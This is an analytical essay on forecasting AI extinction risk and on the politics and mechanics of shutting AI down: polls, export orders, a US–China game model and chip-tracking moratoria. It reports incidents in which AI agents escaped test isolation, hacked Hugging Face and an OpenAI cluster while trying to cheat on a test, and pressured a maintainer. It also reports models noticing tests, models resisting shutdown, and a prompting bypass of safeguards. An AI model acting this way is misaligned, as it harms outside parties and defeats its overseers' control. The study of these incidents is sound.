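One way to pay forecasters before any extinction is to have them predict opinions about it instead. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders bet on the results of the next large survey of AI researchers. In May 2026, 49 traders gave a 69% chance that the median researcher would put the probability of such outcomes above 5%. The market can pay out as soon as the survey is published, but the result will show only what researchers think.

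Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* relies on later and supposedly wiser judges. Its creator plans to poll experts in 2100, including any superintelligences, on what risk people in 2023 should have assigned to extinction or a worse fate by 2075. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. One of them objected that the judges will live in a world that survived, so hindsight will make the danger look smaller than it was. Another replied that historians discuss the risks of the Cuban Missile Crisis without enormous hindsight bias.

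Reciprocal scoring has the best experimental support so far. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. If people expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and expects such modelling to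 lead to the same number.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching another group's median could keep a shared bias about extinction even if they work hard. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%, earns the most by reporting 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a biased answer from forecasters with strong records. This is less reassuring for extinction, because those records come from short-term questions.

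They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by random draw. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

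| | Error in the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control group | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both scored groups clearly beat the control group. They did about equally well on the central forecast, but the group scored on real outcomes did better across the full range (p = 0.03). Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a panel of known experts, whereas the proposed method has comparable groups predict each other. The participants may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth. However, Lehmann's review also describes an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) in which scoring people against their peers' combined forecast improved judgments of unlikely events about as much as scoring them against real outcomes.

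The 2022 tournament on existential risk used reciprocal scoring for some of its rewards. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that bad incentives probably don't explain the low forecasts, because most of the money depended on something other than predicting extinction. It adds that survival to 2100 would barely show whether 0.4% or 3% had been the better estimate. Those estimates imply survival chances of 99.6% and 97%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

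The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were best at predicting the others' views also gave lower risks of extinction. This might mean that good judges think the risk is low, or that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what is typical. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* supports the second, more cautious reading. By the time of that analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and the experts had given 24.6%. The participants' short-term records therefore provide little support for the low extinction forecasts.

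Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that ends at random and pays most traders according to a later trader's forecast. If a trader reports *p* and the later trader reports *r*, the payment rises and falls with:

*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)

The first trader's expected payment is highest when their report, *p*, equals *r*, the report they expect from the later trader. If the later trader will know everything the first one knows and more, and will answer honestly, that expectation is the first trader's own belief. The first trader is paid while everyone is still alive. For extinction, the difficulty is finding a later trader who knows more.

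Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses using a chain of short markets for questions about 2100. Traders today would bet on the price in five years, traders then would bet on the price five years later, and only the last group would bet on the outcome. The chain might work for the article's example, whether America's economy will be larger than China's, but it would fail for extinction. Traders in 2095 would have only five years to wait and could never collect on a bet that extinction would happen, so those seeking profit would push the price low whatever the danger. Traders in 2090 would foresee this and bet on a low price too, as would each earlier group back to the present. Ending the chain with a survey of experts would avoid this problem, but the price would then be a forecast of the survey's result.

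Reciprocal scoring can also separate the effect of a shutdown from what forecasters would learn from news of one. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had panels of superforecasters estimate how 13 American covid policies would change the number of deaths if the government imposed them immediately. The panels largely agreed, though nobody could check the estimates directly. Researchers could use the same method to have panels forecast the risk of extinction with and without an immediate moratorium, and pay them within weeks. Close agreement would show that skilled forecasters share a view of what a moratorium would do, though that view could be wrong.

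## What would lead people to shut AI down, and what holds them back

Before anyone shuts down an AI because it is dangerous, somebody has to notice the danger. Other people then have to believe the warning, attribute the danger to the AI, and decide that keeping the AI running would be worse than stopping it. Finally, someone with the power to stop the AI has to act.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have. All five would then succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so people would let about two dangers in three continue. If three such dangers arose independently, people would stop at least one about 70% of the time. But the same step may fail every time. A government that keeps AI running this year because it fears China will probably still fear China next year, so a series of near misses may improve the odds much less than this arithmetic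 suggests.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into real outside systems during security tests. The best-documented case happened at OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents the company had meant to isolate reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody had directed them to attack either company. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1.

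In late May an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes the company's technical report on what happened next. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. In early July the agents caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed after engineers made repairs.

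People noticed the behaviour but did not think it was dangerous enough to interrupt a test. One likely reason is that they were testing the agents' ability to hack and expected them to do alarming things.

The next failure was in identifying the intruder. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, and realised only on 20 July that the intruder was its own AI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the delay between the breach and this discovery at a week. The agents' separate attack on OpenAI's systems finally raised the alarm. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI, the company best placed to stop them, might have continued to see itself as a possible victim.

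The agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several of its clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible about eight weeks after first seeing unauthorised behaviour. The delay did limited damage because the agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test, but agents with worse aims would have had plenty of time to do more.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also expects staff to pause whatever set off a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes should help at least one company notice problems and act on them.

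### When people share the blame

Other developers had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The testers and the models were both at fault. Which fault people emphasise matters because a misconfigured test is a reason to test more carefully, whereas a model that disregards such evidence may be a reason to stop using it.

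OpenAI's case is ambiguous in the same way. The company found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software, so it can fairly describe the incident as a lapse in safeguards. The LessWrong commentator complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary and is fixing symptoms. Repairs are enough if OpenAI is right, but if the commentator is right, better safeguards might hide the problem until the models are more capable.

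The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had trouble with one of its own tests, which began on 25 July. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another laboratory's. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer, though no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test. This makes problems harder to notice, because good behaviour is less reassuring when a model knows it is being tested.

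### A shutdown that probably counts

OpenAI responded on 23 July by stopping every copy of Internal Model 1 that it had found, and two days later it suspended all training and use of the model. It had overlooked one little-used version, which kept running until 29 July. OpenAI also quarantined the weights, which keeps them out of use but doesn't destroy them.

This probably meets the criteria of ZA50, the question of whether developers will try to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI of their own before 2050. Manifold's wording counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking behaviour, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, so it almost certainly cost more than the required $5 million. The testers hadn't asked the agents to hack Hugging Face, and the criteria don't require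 a permanent shutdown, though a strict judge could object that the testers had asked them to hack something, or that quarantined weights can return to service.

A forecaster who accepts this should put ZA50 close to 100%, well above the 66% that Manifold's traders once gave it. The effect on their forecast of extinction is less clear. In 2023 the experts in *Conditional Trees* expected to raise theirs from 17% to about 24% after such a shutdown, but they were imagining an unspecified event at any time before 2050. They might react more strongly to one that came after three years, or less strongly to one that killed nobody. OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdowns for severe misbehaviour. If it succeeds, events that meet the criteria could become routine, and forecasters would learn very little from each.

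### Fear of extinction and fear of the next incident

The most obvious motive for a larger shutdown is the fear that AI will kill everyone, but people can't check the danger before deciding. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates ranging from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given his own estimate, told CNN that anyone who gives one is making a wild guess.

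Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks it is a mistake to wait for agreement before pausing AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) estimates, without claiming precision, about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. The figure reflects basic disputes about AI that Irving expects to stay open until it is too late to change course, which is why Irving wants a pause now. If Irving is right, people who insist on proof before they believe a warning will never act in time. But the same argument would justify stopping many technologies whose risks are hard to rule out, so it works only for someone who already thinks the danger is fairly likely.

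In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously. Some of those more worried about misuse might want strict control over who can use AI rather than a general shutdown.

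A warning shot could make the danger easier to believe. OpenAI calls its July incident a warning shot, and it slowed the company for some months but did not lead to a general halt. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to safety work, and at the end of August was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. In September it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its share offering (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). By early December, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available.

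Warnings that do little harm may also teach people to ignore warnings, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's responders. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to cause a much more harmful event by 2050, but that might come too late. Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the OpenAI incident, felt that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as unsure that another warning shot will come in time.

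### Jobs, data centres and rivals

People can also want to stop AI for reasons other than extinction. Seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Their main reasons were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

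These motives have an advantage because people don't need an expert to explain concerns such as their electricity bills. They also lead people to oppose different things. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing work to self-driving trucks that run day and night. The Sanders–Casar bill would not remove that threat, since released systems would apparently stay in service. Blocking a local data centre may move it to another county. A national moratorium on data centres, which Senator Sanders also wants, would slow the growth of compute without switching off any existing model.

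The groups don't always trust each other. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction lets executives avoid addressing the harms their products already cause. The article appeared in September, just after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had urged a slowdown. Lennard finds the timing of their calls suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. A reader persuaded by this argument would discount the executives' warnings but might still vote to stop the data centres.

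Fear of a rival's lead gives a country a reason to stop the rival's AI, through export controls, sabotage or an attack, but also a reason to keep its own running. A government might therefore do a lot to suppress AI abroad without reducing the total danger.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and far fewer want it to stop. In the Associated Press–NORC poll of 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, also found that people preferred to slow development rather than stop it.

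Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of likely voters on barring AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban won 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost 21% to 66% against mandatory safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centres, worded the same way in both questions, fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to meet such standards. The institute concludes that voters reject an unregulated industry more than they want prohibition.

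Support for pausing AI is much higher when polls don't offer a middle option. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported the Sanders–Casar proposal for a pause, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. When Quinnipiac offered four options later that month, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Many supporters of the bill would probably have been content with a slowdown if the poll had offered one. The rest of Quinnipiac's answers appear in elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the poll.

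In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, nearly a third of respondents had no opinion on the softer question of whether a slowdown would be good or bad.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
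| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
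| AP–NORC, 24–28 September | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | US adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |

Campaigners sometimes overstate poll results. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a Future of Life Institute poll from October 2025 in which 5% of Americans supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone can want regulation and still want America to win the race. In the same poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that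 it is safe, which is a better measure of support for the institute's proposed prohibition.

The polls also give conflicting results by age. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 41% of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. In the AP–NORC poll, people under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to say AI was moving too fast. Young people may have become more worried over the summer, or they may dislike the pace of a technology that otherwise excites them.

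The most useful poll for forecasting a ban is one that offers the same options politicians will face. If Congress can pass mandatory standards, most voters will probably be satisfied. If moderate bills keep failing, voters will be left with a ban or nothing, and in June they preferred the ban by more than three to one. Companies that defeat moderate regulation could therefore make a ban more popular.

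### Those who believe and those who decide

The people most alarmed in autumn 2026 mostly lacked the authority to stop anything. Coxon's warning drew support from current and former staff at several companies. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said no single company or country could solve the problem. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Resigning attracts attention, but a worried employee who leaves can no longer take part in the company's decisions about what to train. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models.

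In November, Senator Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari renewed their calls for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes Sanders urging "the new Democratic majority" to pass both, along with a data-centre moratorium. But a president can veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

President Donald Trump's reasons for resisting limits on AI have shifted from denying the danger to objecting to what the United States would lose by stopping. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he accepted guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that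 "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A verified deal with China could address his later objection, but not the belief that the danger is invented.

For now the administration relies on a voluntary accord with about twenty technology executives. The accord includes independent evaluations of their models but no new binding federal rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

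On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would halt development by itself. A duty to disclose incidents could still matter, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each spent several days investigating its own side of the same attack.

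### Money, habit and hope

Stopping AI would be expensive even for people who think it dangerous. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google plan to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which also calls AI an engine of American economic growth. Investors press companies to build quickly, and a company preparing to sell shares has another reason to avoid a long pause. This pressure varies, since AI stocks fell during September's alarm. If investors came to expect a shutdown, they would invest less, and a shutdown would then cost less.

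Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it gets worse. They may dislike what AI does to society and still not want to give up their own assistant. Samuel Butler worried about people who need the machines they want to destroy, and the investigation at OpenAI showed a dependence already close to the one he described. There was far too much material for people to read in time, so the outside investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have caught it.

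Hope for AI's benefits also holds people back from shutting it down. Supporters of rapid progress expect it to cure diseases and end scarcity, and CBS News found that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI. People who expect such benefits will need stronger evidence of danger before they agree to stop it.

### Why neither side wants to stop alone

Rivalry can keep AI development going even if everyone would prefer to stop. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to halt work on superintelligence or race to build it. The numbers below are invented values that each country places on each outcome, with the American value first.

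| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both countries prefer a joint halt, worth 6 to each, to a race worth 3. But the United States does better by racing whether China halts (8 instead of 6) or races (3 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification lowers the expected value of cheating. Let *v* be the chance that inspectors expose cheating early enough for the other country to restart, which leads to an ordinary race. Cheating on a country that has halted is then worth 8(1 − *v*) + 3*v*, or 8 − 5*v*. When *v* is above 40%, this is less than the 6 a country gets if both halt, so each country would keep to the deal if it were sure that the other would.

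Neither can be sure, though. A country that halts while the other cheats gets 3*v* on average, which is still less than the 3 it would get by racing. If *p* is the chance that the other side halts, halting is the better choice when:

*p* > 3(1 − *v*) / (1 + 2*v*)

If inspections succeed half the time, a country has to be at least 75% confident in the other country to make a deal. If they succeed 80% of the time, 23% is enough. Moderately better inspections can greatly reduce the trust a deal requires, even if they are still imperfect.

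An incident could also change the values by convincing both governments that a race endangers everyone, whoever wins. Suppose this subtracts 3 from the value each government gives to every outcome in which at least one country races.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

After the fright, racing against a country that has halted is worth only 5 points, so neither country would want to break a joint halt, even without inspections. But if China races, halting is still 3 points worse for the United States than racing. Each country would therefore still need to be 75% confident that the other will halt before halting itself. Inspections that work 80% of the time would lower that threshold to about 11%.

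The fright can stop the race only if both countries share it. If only the United States is frightened, China still prefers to race whatever the Americans do. The Americans can foresee this, so they race too, despite being more frightened. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk and that giving up on international policy would be premature. If he is right about China, the two governments may already be closer to the second table than the "China will build it anyway" argument implies.

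The tables also fit companies, and may explain why executives who call for a slowdown keep building. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November about losing control of superintelligence, the statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down. An executive who sincerely wants everyone to stop but fears stopping alone would behave this way, and so would one who only wants to sound responsible. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run is better evidence of real concern, because the company gave something up. Unlike countries, companies are subject to a government that can order all of them to stop and punish any that don't.

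Some people's beliefs don't fit either table. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax, or who expects to win easily, may prefer a race to a joint halt, in which case inspections would not help. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, sees no benefit in winning and has little reason to fear stopping alone, because their country would be no worse off than if it had joined the race.

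Governments also have options between halting and racing. They could begin with a one-month pause, or a limit on only the largest training runs, and continue if the other side does the same. A country that paused for a month while its rival kept going would lose only that month, which is a much smaller loss than the table's zero implies. Small steps like this need less trust, but they work only if there is time to take several. If AI progresses as fast as Cotra expects, losing even a month might matter a great deal.

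## How a shutdown would be carried out and where it could fail

After deciding to stop an AI, people still have to find every copy, switch each one off and prevent anyone from restarting it. A company can do this to most copies of its own model within hours, but nobody has a proven way to do it to every advanced model in the world.

### A developer withdraws its own model

Most customers use a model over the internet, on servers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can withdraw the model by refusing their requests. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of its two newest models within hours of a government order, and it restored access the day after the government relented. A voluntary withdrawal would work the same way and be just as easy to reverse.

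Some copies are harder to reach. Companies build models into their own software, sometimes through another firm's platform. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to check whether a vendor could keep sending requests to a suspended model. A developer can also lose track of copies on its own servers. When OpenAI shut down Internal Model 1 in July, it missed one version, which ran for another six days.

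Outsiders can see that a public model has been withdrawn, but they usually can't see what its developer still does with it, and they have to take the developer's word on whether the weights were deleted. A developer that keeps the weights, as OpenAI did, can bring the model back at any time, and one that deletes them still has the code, data and staff to train something similar. Some models have also resisted shutdown in researchers' experiments.

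A company that withdraws its best model alone may lose its customers to a rival. In early June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company indicated that it would not pause by itself, because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

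A government can take the decision away from the company. The clearest case so far began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards through prompting.

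On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

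Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It cited two authorities:

- section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries such as Russia and China;
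- a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The section on military intelligence fits the order poorly, because the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and didn't identify a military-intelligence use. More basically, using a model over the internet may not export anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a customer of Fable sees only its answers, never its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers. A company that challenged the order in court on 23 June argued that access to a model is not a release.

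In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the government's authority was at least plausible. Model weights are clearly technology, and some dangerous answers might be too. It is more doubtful that the law covers remote use in general. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law plainly covered it already.

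The government and Anthropic also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor, known software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Still, Anthropic had itself judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, so the government had some reason to worry about anything that weakened Fable's safeguards.

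The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models and to supply compute for testing them.

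Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, was delighted by the ban. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira says the government behaved like "a clown show", but that nobody can now call it unimaginable for a government to pause AI. The Center for AI Safety thinks a government willing to block models because of their hacking ability could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. The head of the responsible bureau encouraged this view at a congressional hearing in July, when he said companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026).

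Critics called the order arbitrary. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government gave no notice, published no criteria and relied on a third party's claim. The government had left alone other models with the same abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models. The bureau's head confirmed in July that other departments had not reviewed the directive, and said the law didn't require them to. However, Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though a request is much weaker than an order.

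The critics and Shapira can both be right. The episode showed that a government can almost immediately switch off a model that runs on the servers of a compliant domestic company. Stopping AI development would take more than that, because Anthropic kept the weights and could go on training other models, and Commerce had no comparable power over the developer of Kimi K2.7. Using this power arbitrarily could also weaken it. R Street expects foreign governments to build or buy alternatives to American models, and as they do, an American order would switch off a smaller share of the AI in use.

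### A moratorium enforced through chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, says that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a pause binding only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A lasting moratorium therefore needs to bind everyone, and the governments enforcing it need something they can count to verify compliance.

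Chips are the best target for a shutdown because so few companies make them. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Most of the chips then go into enormous data centres that use as much electricity as entire power stations produce. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports Plan A's estimate that the United States and China, working together, could track down 98.5% of existing chips, using sales records for those outside the giant sites, but nobody has carried out such a search.

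Plan A and the agreement by Scher and colleagues both depend on keeping track of chips. Plan A calls for a short pause followed by slower, supervised progress. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue.

MIRI's draft articles (2025) ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any retraining of an existing model above 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill and less than the compute used to train some models already in circulation, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations)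 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using those models but could not train them again.

The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100s in one place would have to put the hardware in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A violator who wanted to reach that total in a month would have to link about 24 such clusters undetected.

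| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | All new training at first, then anything above a capability ceiling that both countries raise together | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train |
| Chips | The two countries declare existing chips, move nearly all of them to licensed data centres and jointly control the supply of new ones | Members locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
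| Inspection | Each country's auditors monitor the other's data centres | Inspectors have continuous access to monitored sites, and can make up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country |
| Duration | About a decade, until around 2040 | As long as AI remains catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades |
| Exit | Researchers become very confident that AI is aligned, and people then hand it some powers of government | Alignment research has years of success behind it, experts agree that its methods work, and controls on misuse are strong |

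*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes Plan A's assessment that even a well-run complete halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might also miss 1.5% of chips. Plan A estimates that a secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, so it aims for the deal to achieve its purpose before then.

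Scher and colleagues think the alignment problem may need more time than that. A five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still be too short. They especially distrust using powerful AI to do the alignment research, because the first systems capable of it may be neither aligned nor controllable. Plan A relies on this approach, with human-level AI confined to guarded data centres. Someone should prefer the MIRI draft if they expect the deal to be stable and more capable AI to be dangerous, and Plan A if they expect the deal to collapse and think confined AI can do useful safety work.

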